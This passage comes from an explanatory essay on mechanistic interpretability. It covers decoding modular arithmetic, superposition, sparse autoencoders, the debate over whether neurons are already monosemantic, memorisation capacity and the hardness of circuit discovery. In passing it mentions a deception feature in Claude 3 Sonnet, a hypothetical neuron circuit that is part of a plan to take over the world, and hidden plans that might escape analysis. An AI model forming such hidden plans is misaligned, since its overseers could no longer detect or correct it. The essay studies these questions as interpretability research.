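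One attempt at a common account has already gone wrong. After the Clock was discovered, researchers proposed a generalised version for other tasks, including combining two rearrangements of a list. But McCracken and colleagues report that Stander and colleagues (2024) studied networks trained on rearrangements under identical conditions and found a different mechanism. Even for modular addition, McCracken and colleagues don't know why adding a layer or a trainable embedding makes some networks use a few frequencies instead of all of them.

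### Why this network could be decoded

Large language models also meet some of the conditions that made this success possible, since researchers can inspect and change every number in an open model. The other conditions are much harder to meet.

The most obvious difference between the small network and a large language model is size. Mistral Large 3 has about three million times as many parameters as the small network, and 61 layers instead of one. The small network also has so few possible inputs that researchers can check a formula on all of them, which is impossible for a language model.

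Another advantage was that the network was trained on only one task, which mathematicians already understood very well. Researchers knew the right answer for every input and could use an existing theory of remainders and waves, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of how to continue a sentence about baseball.

Simple mathematics is less helpful when the task is only a small part of what a network does. GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, can complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Hanna and colleagues (2023) partly decoded this ability and found neurons that raise the scores of later years and lower those of earlier ones. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, studies the same task with a newer method that trains an auxiliary network to imitate the neurons. The paper also finds features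 that favour larger numbers, but one of the strongest favours years such as 62 even when the starting year is 90. Goodfire can't fully explain this, and suggests that the feature may look different in isolation than in combination with the others.

Park (2026) argues in *Automation Without Understanding*, an essay on why mathematical training matters for AI, that researchers could decode the network only because they knew enough Fourier mathematics to recognise it there. Work on modular multiplication supports this argument. Earlier studies had found waves of nearly every frequency in networks that learned to multiply, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this finding to the use of the wrong version of the Fourier transform. When the version suited to multiplication is used, the networks again show only a few frequencies.

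The network can turn multiplication into addition. With a modulus of 7, every number from 1 to 6 is the remainder of a power of 3. For example, 6 is the remainder of 3³ and 5 is the remainder of 3⁵. To multiply 6 by 5, add the exponents to get 3⁸. The remainders repeat every six powers, so 3⁸ has the same remainder as 3², which is 2. Direct multiplication gives 30, which also leaves 2. The network can therefore do the addition on a circle, with the numbers arranged by exponent instead of by size. Someone who looks for waves with the numbers arranged by size will not see a simple pattern. With a language model, researchers often don't know which order or mathematical tool would reveal a simple pattern, or whether one exists.

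The work took a lot of human time for such a small network. When Nanda published the first results, he wrote in *Interlude* that he had left Anthropic a few months earlier and had since been taking time off and doing independent research. This suggests that the first version took months at most, but the later paper involved four more researchers and describes "significant amounts of manual effort". Nanda and colleagues expected larger models to require automated methods, and they were unsure whether everything such models do has an explanation that people can understand.

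## Why single neurons are hard to read

In the network that learned modular addition, one kind of formula described most of the neurons. Researchers usually have no formula to look for, so they run a trained network on many inputs, collect the ones that make a neuron most active, and try to work out what those inputs have in common.

In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues examined individual neurons in InceptionV1, a 2014 network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. They found much of the network easier to read than they had expected. Some neurons responded to curves, and they could see from the connections how later neurons combined the curves into circles. Other neurons responded to eyes, snouts, fur and tongues, and fed into a neuron for dog heads.

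One neuron in an image network responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. When this neuron is active, an observer can't tell from it whether the picture contains a cat or a car, and its connections to later neurons are just as ambiguous. Language models have polysemantic neurons too. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (messages a browser sends to a website).

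Either the network stores unrelated things in one neuron, or the things are related in a way that observers have missed. For several years, most researchers believed that networks mix unrelated things. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and the rest of the field had been wrong.

### Five features in two numbers

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates it with two neurons that store five concepts, including a dog, an apple and a heart.

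Two activations are the coordinates of a point on a plane, so each feature can have its own direction. Five evenly spaced directions are 72° apart. Suppose that dog is at 0°, apple at 72° and heart at 144°, followed by river at 216° and violin at 288°. To store an apple, the network sets the activations to 0.31 and 0.95, the coordinates of the point at 72°. To check for a feature, a later layer multiplies the activations by that feature's coordinates and adds the products. If the input contains one feature, the result is the cosine of the angle between the stored feature and the one being checked:

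- for the same feature, cos 0° = 1
- for a neighbour, cos 72° = 0.31
- for the other two features, cos 144° = −0.81

So when the input contains only a dog, the check for a dog gives 1, but the checks for an apple and a violin also give 0.31. A bias and a cut-off at zero can remove this error. Subtracting 0.31 from every result and replacing negative numbers with zero leaves 0.69 for the dog and nothing for the rest. The same correction has different effects when two features are present:

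| In the input | Dog | Apple | Heart | River | Violin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog and apple | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog and heart | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neighbouring features can be active at the same time without causing problems. But when the features for a dog and a heart are both active, they largely cancel out, and the only signal left is for an apple, even though the input doesn't contain one.

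The scheme is therefore useful only if the features rarely occur together. If each one is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together in about 0.1% of inputs. Overlap is the better choice in this case, because a network that used its two activations for dog and apple alone would never confuse them but would miss a heart, river or violin in about 3% of inputs. If each feature is present in 30% of inputs, two or more occur together in 47% of inputs, so confusion is common.

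In 2022, researchers at Anthropic and Harvard showed that gradient descent can produce this arrangement. They trained very small networks to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were always present, the networks stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the networks stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

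A large model has far more room for overlapping features. Mistral Large 3 uses vectors of 7,168 numbers, and two random directions in that space typically overlap by about 1/√7,168, or 0.012. The combined error from several active features grows only with the square root of their number, so 100 of them would disturb the reading of another feature by about 0.12.

In the pentagon, the first neuron's activation is 1 for a dog and 0.31 for an apple or a violin. Someone who studied only this neuron would see it respond to dogs, apples and violins, and would find no connection between them.

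However, a polysemantic neuron isn't proof of superposition. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives several ways to have one without the other. For example, a network could use two neurons to store two features, a dog at 45° and a heart at −45°. These directions are at right angles, so they don't overlap. But the first neuron responds equally to both features, because the dog's coordinates are (0.71, 0.71) and the heart's are (0.71, −0.71).

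### How sparse autoencoders separate features

If features are directions rather than neurons, researchers need a way to find the directions. The best-known tool is the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that they train on the activations of the network they want to study. It rewrites each list of activations *x* as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

$$f = \max(0,\ W_1x + b_1), \qquad \hat{x} = W_2f + b_2$$

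Here *f* lists how strongly each dictionary item is present, and *x̂* is the attempt to rebuild the original activations from those items. Gradient descent sets the parameters *W* and *b* by reducing

$$\text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises the use of many items, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. Each item in the dictionary has a direction of length 1, so the program can't avoid the second penalty by lengthening the directions.

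In the pentagon, an apple produces the activations 0.31 and 0.95. A dictionary that contained only the two neurons' axes could rebuild these perfectly, with a penalty of 0.31 + 0.95 = 1.26 (times λ). One that contained the apple's direction would need only that item at strength 1, for a penalty of 1 (times λ). Over many inputs, the penalty favours directions that often occur on their own. The program doesn't label the features it finds, so a person or another model still has to examine the inputs that activate each one.

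Bricken and colleagues used this method on a transformer with one layer of 512 neurons, and studied a dictionary of 4,096 features in detail. One feature responded to Arabic script and another to DNA sequences. No single neuron was equivalent to the Arabic feature, and the closest one responded to a mixture of languages. A rater scored neurons and features from 0 to 14 for interpretability, without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0 and the median feature scored 12.

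The features depended partly on the size of the dictionary. A small dictionary had one feature for Base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits, and a larger dictionary had three, which responded to different kinds of Base64 text. The researcher chooses how finely to divide the features, so it is difficult to say how many a network has.

In 2024, Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models at the time, with dictionaries of up to 34 million features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in pictures and in text in several languages. When the researchers held this feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model produced text identifying itself as the bridge. Other features responded to errors in computer code and to descriptions of deception. The researchers warned that a feature for lying doesn't show that the model is lying,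 since the model must also represent lies to process text about them.

These results are good evidence that a model's activations contain recognisable directions that single neurons don't show on their own, although later researchers found that some of the usual quality scores are about as good for networks with random weights. The results are weaker evidence for superposition, because a sparse autoencoder could also split a neuron that detects one broad property into several narrower features, as it did with Base64.

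### The V-shape detector

Cammarata had seen the pictures that activate the cat-and-car neuron hundreds of times. In a passage that thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata describes looking at them again and asking what one thing the neuron might detect. He concluded almost at once that it detects a V-shape, which both a cat's face and the front of a car can have.

This description also fits other inputs. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, the neuron responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail. An arbitrary pairing of cats and cars would give no reason to expect a response to flames. Cammarata reports more than a hundred neurons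 in InceptionV1 that detect a pose or shape shared by cars, dogs and other objects.

Cammarata also rejects the other well-known example from *Zoom In*, in which information from a car neuron seemed to spread across several dog neurons. He and Olah had assumed that later neurons would recover the car from the right combination of these neurons, but he now says that no later neuron uses that combination. He doesn't know of any other published circuit of this kind.

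Cammarata's most interesting evidence comes from retraining the network. In the original InceptionV1, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, which he attributes to architectural faults that made the deep layers learn badly. When he retrained the model with architectural improvements discovered since then, at the same size and on the same data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

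He then trained versions that differed in size by a factor of up to 300. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader concepts. A small network might have one neuron for all cars, while a larger one had separate neurons for many kinds of car. If networks mix unrelated things when they run out of neurons, the smallest versions should have had the most confusing neurons. The result is therefore hard to reconcile with superposition as the main cause of the confusing neurons in InceptionV1. But it rests on Cammarata's own judgement of which neurons are easy to interpret, which may be biased because he was looking for order.

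### How a neuron might acquire several meanings

Cammarata's alternative is "recursive generalisation", in which a neuron comes to detect patterns related to the one it first detected during training. In a language model, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". An observer who saw only the trained network might conclude that the neuron responded to both a pair of letters and an English phrase for no reason.

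Gradient descent could plausibly produce such a chain. A neuron that is active on "diy" can raise the probability of words such as "kit" and "project", which also often follow "do it yourself". If the neuron is already slightly active on that phrase, a higher activation lowers the loss, so training strengthens the weights that make the neuron respond to it. Each step joins related things, but the two ends of the chain may have little in common.

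A neuron can also seem arbitrary because of the tools researchers use to study it. thezvi quotes Cammarata's account of a neuron in a large language model that responded to the letters "pr", but also to web addresses written in Base64 and to some Bengali text. He thought the mixture was arbitrary until he decoded the addresses and found words containing "pr". Another neuron responded to the *Titanic* and to passages that seemed unrelated to it. In many of those passages the next word was "boat", which the software missed because it examined only the preceding text.

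The *Titanic* neuron shows why Cammarata wants to describe neurons by their effects. In a passage quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, he writes that he used to think of neurons as nouns, such as "car" or "curve", and now thinks of them more as "control flow", the part of a program that determines which steps run next. On this view, a neuron that lets through information relevant to boats has one function, even if it does this in many kinds of text.

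Cammarata lists superposition as one of five possible causes of polysemantic neurons, along with poor tools, poor explanations, poor learning and recursive generalisation. But he argues that superposition is rare enough for researchers to study neurons directly, without first training a sparse autoencoder to untangle them. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

### What the percentages count

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, have one main function. This figure attracted the most attention.

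A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. The activation of the neuron worked by hand earlier could never fall below zero. In Qwen3-32B, as in Mistral Large 3, each neuron multiplies one weighted sum by a smoothly curved function of another. Suppose the function turns a sum of 3 into 2.86. If the other sum is 2, the activation is 5.7, and if it is −2, the activation is −5.7. The model multiplies the neuron's output vector by this number and adds the result to the vector for the token. The two poles therefore change the token's vector in opposite directions, and they can be active in quite different kinds of text.

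Cammarata also went back to GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model in which he and his colleagues had tried to describe every neuron in 2023. The results don't all count the same thing:

| Year | Model | What was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-2 XL | 307,200 neurons | 1.7% interpretable |
| 2026 | GPT-2 XL | random sample of 500 neurons | about 70% have one main meaning |
| 2026 | Qwen3-32B | neuron poles | about 90% have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, 2–4% not yet understood |

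The two results for GPT-2 XL are the easiest to compare because they come from the same network. Chance differences in a sample of 500 would move the 70% by only about four points in either direction, so they can't explain the increase, but differences in the tools and the test can. In 2023, the language model GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron and used it to guess the neuron's activation at each word, and the researchers checked how well the guesses matched. A neuron could fail this test because it was a mixture, or because GPT-4 described it badly or guessed badly. The newer figure comes from judging, with better AI tools, whether a neuron has one main meaning, which is less demanding than requiring a description to predict the activation at each word.

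The change from 1.7% to 90% is even less informative, since the networks and the units counted also differ. thezvi likewise writes that the two figures are not an "apples-to-apples" comparison. Neurons in GPT-2 XL can hardly go below zero, so each effectively has one pole, while each neuron in Qwen3-32B has two. If each pole independently had a 90% chance of having one main role, both poles would have one in only 81% of neurons. A neuron with two unrelated roles, one at each pole, could also count as two successes.

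Cammarata acknowledges how much the number depends on his thresholds. One neuron, for instance, activates most strongly for Donald Trump and more weakly for MAGA hats and people connected with him. Whether it has one function or several related ones depends on how weak an activation must be before a researcher ignores it. In the samples he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures, but these samples were small. He thinks a single score matters less than why things share a neuron, and says he kept a rough number because early readers felt lost without one.

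### Is "one main job" too loose?

Neel Nanda, who worked on decoding the modular addition network and now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

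A loose definition is a problem because a clever observer can find a connection in almost any list, even a random one. Hyperdimensional describes an imaginary neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and cigarette-wrapping machines, all made in Italy. The example is meant to show how observers can overlook a real connection. But the description "made in Italy" would be convincing only if it also predicted the neuron's response to inputs that the observer hadn't used to find it, such as a response to Italian spectacles and none to a red sports car from Japan.

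A paper by Cammarata and his colleagues at Goodfire includes tests of this kind. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents investigate neurons in another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and write short descriptions. A second model received only the descriptions and had to do three things with them:

- It distinguished passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
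- It estimated the neuron's strong activations token by token. When the researchers removed the neuron and used these estimates instead, they repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
- It wrote new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

These results are much better evidence that a description fits than a person's impression is, but they don't show that a neuron has only one meaning. A list of unrelated things, such as "academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests or Korean text", could also predict a neuron's activation well.

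Tigges and colleagues approach that question by tracing which earlier neurons caused each strong activation and which later neurons used the result. They then group activations with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons have either a single mode or one mode that accounts for nearly all of their effect. One neuron is mainly about Colorado and has a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and that the label can depend on what someone counts as one concept. Their method partly answers Nanda's complaint because it replaces a judgement about meaning with a measurement of connections, but their claim is more modest than the title of Cammarata's essay.

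### Evidence from outside Goodfire

A neuron's role can look different depending on whether researchers examine its inputs or its output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that raises the score of the word "John" both in a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron's inputs suggest a mix of computer security and the Bible, but its effect on the output is the same in both cases. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention "John".

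Shone and Dunlap report that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This supports Cammarata's view that many neurons seem harder to read than they are. The result doesn't rule out neurons that add different concepts in different contexts, because such a neuron would never add those concepts at the same time.

Months before Cammarata's essay, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) reported that neurons can describe a model's circuits as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do. This weakens one argument for sparse autoencoders, which is that a few features can describe a circuit that would otherwise require a large number of neurons. In a standard test of whether a model makes verbs agree with their subjects, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's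 behaviour.

If circuits built from neurons are about as small as circuits built from sparse autoencoder features, researchers don't need to train a sparse autoencoder or risk it misrepresenting the original network. But a small circuit can still contain polysemantic neurons. If a neuron responds to both plural nouns and Korean text, a researcher who tests only English sentences will see only its response to plural nouns. Arora and colleagues' result therefore weakens the practical case for sparse autoencoders more than the case for superposition.

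### What the strong activations leave out

Nanda's other objection, reported by Hindustan Times, is that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee a full picture. In a deliberately absurd example, a neuron for pointed objects might, in combination with one for socks, be part of a plan to take over the world. The same problem arises in the pentagon, where neither activation identifies an apple on its own and a later layer has to use the combination.

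Weak activations could also carry information that descriptions of the strong ones miss. To test this, Tigges and colleagues used a model that selects groups of neurons, totaling 4,096 per layer, for each token. They kept the 320 strongest activations in each layer and set the other 92.2% to zero. The loss rose by only 2.9%, so most of the weak activations contribute little on average. They could still matter in rare cases, which are the ones that concern people who worry about hidden plans in networks.

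The result also comes from only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models need if their loss may rise by the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of dense models.

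Goodfire's figure also looks less impressive by this method, because the removal test didn't remove any of a group of neurons that run for every token. When inneratom-ai counts this group, the share of active neurons the model keeps rises from 8% to about 18%, or to 12% if all the active neurons are ranked together. These measurements don't show whether any neuron is polysemantic, and nobody else has confirmed them yet. But they mean that a complete explanation of one token in a large model might have to cover hundreds of thousands of neurons, even if each had a clear meaning.

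Overlap is unavoidable in the vectors that pass between layers. Each layer of Mistral Large 3 has roughly 528,000 neurons, and all of them add their outputs to a vector of 7,168 numbers. A space with 7,168 dimensions has at most 7,168 directions at right angles to each other, so many of the neurons' outputs must overlap. Cammarata could be right that neurons are mostly clean, but these vectors would still need some method of untangling.

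### Observations that would decide between the accounts

The disagreement is partly about words, since one person may describe a neuron that responds to V-shapes as having one meaning and another may describe it as having two. But superposition and recursive generalisation also lead to different predictions.

Training the same network again from different random starting values could help show why single neurons respond to several features. If neurons combine unrelated features because those features rarely occur together, many combinations are about equally good, so one network might pair cats with cars and the next might pair cats with bridges. If neurons group things that are similar for the network's purposes, the same groups should keep appearing. Researchers could test this by matching neurons across many training runs and counting how often each combination returns.

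Saved copies of a network from different points in training would also help to tell recursive generalisation from superposition. Recursive generalisation predicts that a neuron's later meanings grow out of earlier ones through intermediate steps, as with "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself". A meaning that appeared without such steps would fit superposition better. The experiments on network size need repeating with language models, by people who don't know which model each neuron came from. Superposition predicts that neurons in smaller models will combine more unrelated things, while Cammarata expects them to have broader meanings.

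Clear examples of later neurons detecting a feature from a combination of polysemantic neurons would be strong evidence for superposition. In 2023, researchers found that no single neuron in the early layers of language models responded only to a phrase such as "social security", but several neurons that each responded to many phrases could together identify it. Researchers would still need to show that later layers use this combination. The dense copy that Korznikov and colleagues made of their sparse network is weaker evidence, because its polysemantic neurons came from imitating the sparse network and not from ordinary training on text.

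Nanda's complaint about loose criteria needs a different test. Researchers could mix passages that activate two unrelated neurons and show them to raters as if they all came from one neuron. If raters found "one main job" in half of these fake neurons, finding it in 90% of real ones would be much weaker evidence than if they had found it in only 2% of the fakes. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90% claim, and a control like this would make its result much easier to interpret.

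## Whether a short explanation exists to be found

Even if every neuron in a large model had one clear meaning, the model might still be too big to understand. Mistral Large 3 has about 32 million neurons. Describing each one in 20 words would take more than 640 million words, and a person reading eight hours a day would need about 15 years to read them all. The reader would forget most of the descriptions, which would still leave out how the neurons work together.

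In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay published by AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that no explanation much shorter than the model itself would be adequate. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might be a paragraph, which is less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, developers could probably replace the model with something far smaller. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote Geoffrey Hinton, who similarly said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether a picture contains a pedestrian, people would have solved that problem ages ago. Short explanations are still possible, but they leave out the rare cases that no simple rule covers, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think that risks often arise in those cases.

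The argument that nobody can fully understand a large model depends on three claims: that the model's abilities rest on a huge number of facts and special cases, that these can't be described much more briefly, and that people can't understand what they can't shorten. Lillicrap and Kording made a similar argument.

An explanation that let a reader predict a model's every output exactly, without any other information, would in effect be a program that does the model's job, so it can't be shorter than the shortest such program. But readers usually know or can look up other information, which can shorten the explanation they need. For example, the ten-word explanation "It names the right sport for nearly every famous athlete" lets anyone with a sports almanac predict thousands of the model's answers.

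### How much a network can store

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much small language models can memorise. They trained the models on random tokens, so that no general pattern could help. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a list of 2,048. Picking one token takes 11 bits, or yes-or-no choices, because 2¹¹ = 2,048, so a sequence contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits.

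A trained model can reduce the number of bits needed to specify a sequence. If it gives every correct token in a 64-token sequence a probability of one half, the sequence takes 64 bits to specify instead of 704, and the model stores the other 640. Morris and colleagues added up these savings over all the sequences and repeated the experiment with increasingly large datasets. The total rose, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, the limit was about 25 million bits, equivalent to the full contents of about 36,000 sequences.

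The computer used 16 bits to store each parameter. Using 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits did not hold memorised data.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, Large 3 could hold about 300 gigabytes, roughly the plain text of half a million novels. This is a long extrapolation, since the models in the experiment had at most 20 million parameters, and other measurements are lower:

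- *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, based on invented facts.
- *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports at least 2 bits for an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that developers train on top of a finished model.
- *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) adapts the method to random labels and gets only about 0.8 bits.

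Even at the lowest figure, Large 3 could store more than 60 gigabytes. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* also cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues (2024) that a model would need about a trillion parameters, as many as Mistral Large 4 has, to memorise every fact in the public database Wikidata. A large model can therefore hold an enormous number of unrelated facts.

But capacity only limits how much a network can store, and doesn't show what it has learned. The network that learned modular addition had about 227,000 parameters, so at the same rate it could have stored around 820,000 bits, about nine times the 87,000 needed to list the answers to all 12,769 possible sums. It had room to memorise every answer, but it learned a method that can be written on one page.

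Models trained on ordinary text also do more than memorise. Morris and colleagues found that their models stored details of individual passages until their capacity was full. With still more data, the models memorised less of this detail and got better at predicting new text, possibly because a model that can't store every passage separately has to share information between them. Commercial models are trained on far more text than they can store. Morris and colleagues mention one with 8 billion parameters and about 7 terabytes of training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold about one two-thousandth of that text.

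The experiments by Morris and colleagues don't show how a language model's contents divide between short rules and facts. They count something as memorised only if a reference model, usually trained on much more text, wouldn't predict it equally well. A famous athlete's sport appears in thousands of articles, so it would largely count as generalisation, although no rule produces it.

It is also hard to prove that no shorter description exists. Mathematicians call the length of the shortest program that produces some data the Kolmogorov complexity of the data, and no algorithm can calculate this length for all data. Researchers can show that data are compressible by compressing them, but a failed attempt is only weak evidence that they can't be compressed. For example, networks that had learned modular multiplication seemed complicated until researchers wrote each number as a power of a fixed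 base and ordered the numbers by exponent.

### An attempt to decode 1,500 facts

*Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023) tried to work out how a language model recalls facts. Given a text such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the open model Pythia 2.8B can name the sport of many athletes. The study used 1,500 of these athletes, who play baseball, basketball or American football. An athlete's sport is hard to guess from the name, so the model must have memorised most of the answers.

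The team first found which parts of the model recall the sport by removing components and checking whether the model could still answer. Two early attention layers bring the first name to the position of the surname. Five feed-forward layers, with about 50,000 neurons in total, then turn the full name into a vector from which the sport can be computed with a weighted sum. Later attention heads carry the answer to the end of the sentence.

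Explaining how the 50,000 neurons do this was harder. One hypothesis was that single neurons recognise a full name and add the sport directly. To test it, the researchers compared each neuron's response to Michael Jordan with its response to people who share only one of his names, such as Keith Jordan or Michael Smith. The neurons that contributed directly to the answer already received inputs specific to the full name. Earlier neurons must have helped recognise the name, so the hypothesis was wrong.

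Another hypothesis was that the earlier layers turn each name into an arbitrary code, and the later layers look up the sport for that code. If so, a classifier trained on some athletes' codes halfway through the process should do no better than chance on other athletes. But its accuracy rose gradually through these layers. A weaker version, in which the network mixes some arbitrary coding with other methods, might still be true, but the team couldn't find a way to prove or disprove it.

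The researchers gave up after six or seven person-months of full-time work. By then they suspected that the mechanism might be fundamentally uninterpretable, but wrote that they were nowhere near ruling out an explanation. With 50,000 neurons and only 1,500 facts, many hypotheses could fit the same data.

Google DeepMind offers a reason for the failure in a later post in the series. A network that follows a rule has to calculate intermediate quantities that researchers can look for, such as the angles in modular addition. In a task of pure memorisation, no property shared by many examples helps with the answer, so there are no useful intermediate quantities to find. Someone could still describe a neuron by listing its output for every athlete, perhaps 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge. Training has found lists that add up to the right answers, but the only explanation of the whole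 computation is the complete table of athletes and their sports.

A choice between three sports takes at most 1.6 bits, so the 1,500 answers in that table fit in about 300 bytes, not counting the names. A program containing the model's answers could replace this part of the network for the listed names. It would give no prediction for any other name, while the network would still produce some answer.

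Most real tasks are less extreme. Google DeepMind gives the example of English plurals, where adding "s" usually works but speakers have to memorise exceptions such as "children". Researchers can hope to find the rule in a network and then list the exceptions.

*Fact Finding* is good evidence that a network can store facts in a way that people can't unravel, even for a narrow task. It is weaker evidence that this makes the rest of the network incomprehensible. People can understand what a telephone directory contains and how others use it without memorizing it. Similarly, the DeepMind team recommends studying how later layers use the facts a network looks up, without trying to explain the lookup itself. They also count their failure to explain the lookup as evidence against the goal of decoding everything in a model.

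### Two networks that draw the same skull

Rules, like facts, can be hard to find if a network stores them untidily. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) proposes that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured if separate mechanisms handle a single idea, and entangled if mechanisms that should be independent interfere with each other. The paper compares the result to messy software in which the same logic has been copied into many files.

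Their main example is a small network that draws a picture. Its inputs are a pixel's two coordinates and its distance from the centre, and its output is the pixel's colour. The picture therefore shows the network's output for every possible input. Researchers can also draw each neuron's activations as a picture.

One version of the network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Visitors chose one or more of 15 pictures as parents, and the program made the next generation by changing the networks that generated them, sometimes by adding neurons. The process had no fixed target, but one line of descent led to a picture of a nearly symmetrical skull.

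To make a copy, Kumar and colleagues rearranged the Picbreeder network into ordinary layers without changing what it calculated. They then replaced its weights with random ones and used gradient descent to train it to reproduce the skull. The two pictures look identical, but the networks are very different inside:

| | Picbreeder network | Copy trained by gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | Appears in early layers and persists | Absent until the final output |
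| Neurons | Separate ones for features such as the outline, eyes and mouth | A patchwork with many more distinct patterns |
| Effect of changing one weight | Often a meaningful change, such as a wider mouth or a wink | A meaningless distortion |

The copy might have the same tidy structure spread across many neurons, as in superposition. Kumar and colleagues tested for this by looking at combinations of neurons and by changing many weights at once in random directions. The copy still looked disorderly, while the Picbreeder network still changed in meaningful ways.

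The skull can be described briefly as one half and its mirror image, with a few small adjustments. The copy draws the same skull, but apparently not by mirroring and adjusting one half. Someone with the Picbreeder network can predict every pixel the copy will draw, but not what will happen if a weight in the copy changes. So there can be a short explanation of what a network does without a short explanation of how it does it.

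The comparison has limits, and Kumar and colleagues call the skull only an analogy for large models. People who liked recognisable pictures shaped the Picbreeder network through many choices. The copy learned from every pixel it had to draw, so it never had to fill in a missing part. A language model has to deal with new text and can't store all its training text separately, which may favour shared mechanisms. Gradient descent with weight decay also produced a tidy method in the modular addition networks.

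Kumar and colleagues point to a mistake by GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Asked to add 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, it correctly answered 9 in all three trials. Asked to add 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 each time. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the model used different procedures for different objects, but a single procedure would also fail if it received one of the numbers incorrectly. Only an inspection of the network could tell these explanations apart. They add that larger models may stop making such mistakes and still be disorganised inside, so correct answers wouldn't refute their hypothesis either.

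### The cost of searching for circuits

A short explanation could exist but take too long to find. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how quickly the time needed to find a circuit grows with network size. They worked with networks made only of layers of neurons, like the feed-forward parts of a transformer.

One problem is to find a group of at most, say, 100 neurons that gives the same output as the whole network for a particular input when all the other neurons are removed. The obvious method is to test every possible group. Twenty neurons can form about a million groups, and 300 neurons can form about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

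Adolfi and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard. A fast method for solving every case would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems, in areas such as timetabling and route planning, for which most computer scientists believe no fast method exists. A method counts as fast if its running time grows like a fixed power of the network's size, such as its cube, rather than doubling with every added neuron. The problem stays hard even when the number of layers is limited. Under the usual assumptions, many of the problems they study don't even have a fast method that guarantees a nearly optimal answer.

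Some less ambitious searches are fast. Suppose a researcher wants a circuit that works on its own and contains at least one neuron whose removal would break it. The whole network works and an empty one doesn't, so if the researcher removes neurons one by one, some removal must break a working circuit. The researcher can find such a removal by repeatedly halving the range in which one must lie, which takes about 20 tests even for the roughly 528,000 neurons in a layer of Large 3. But the resulting circuit may contain many unnecessary neurons.

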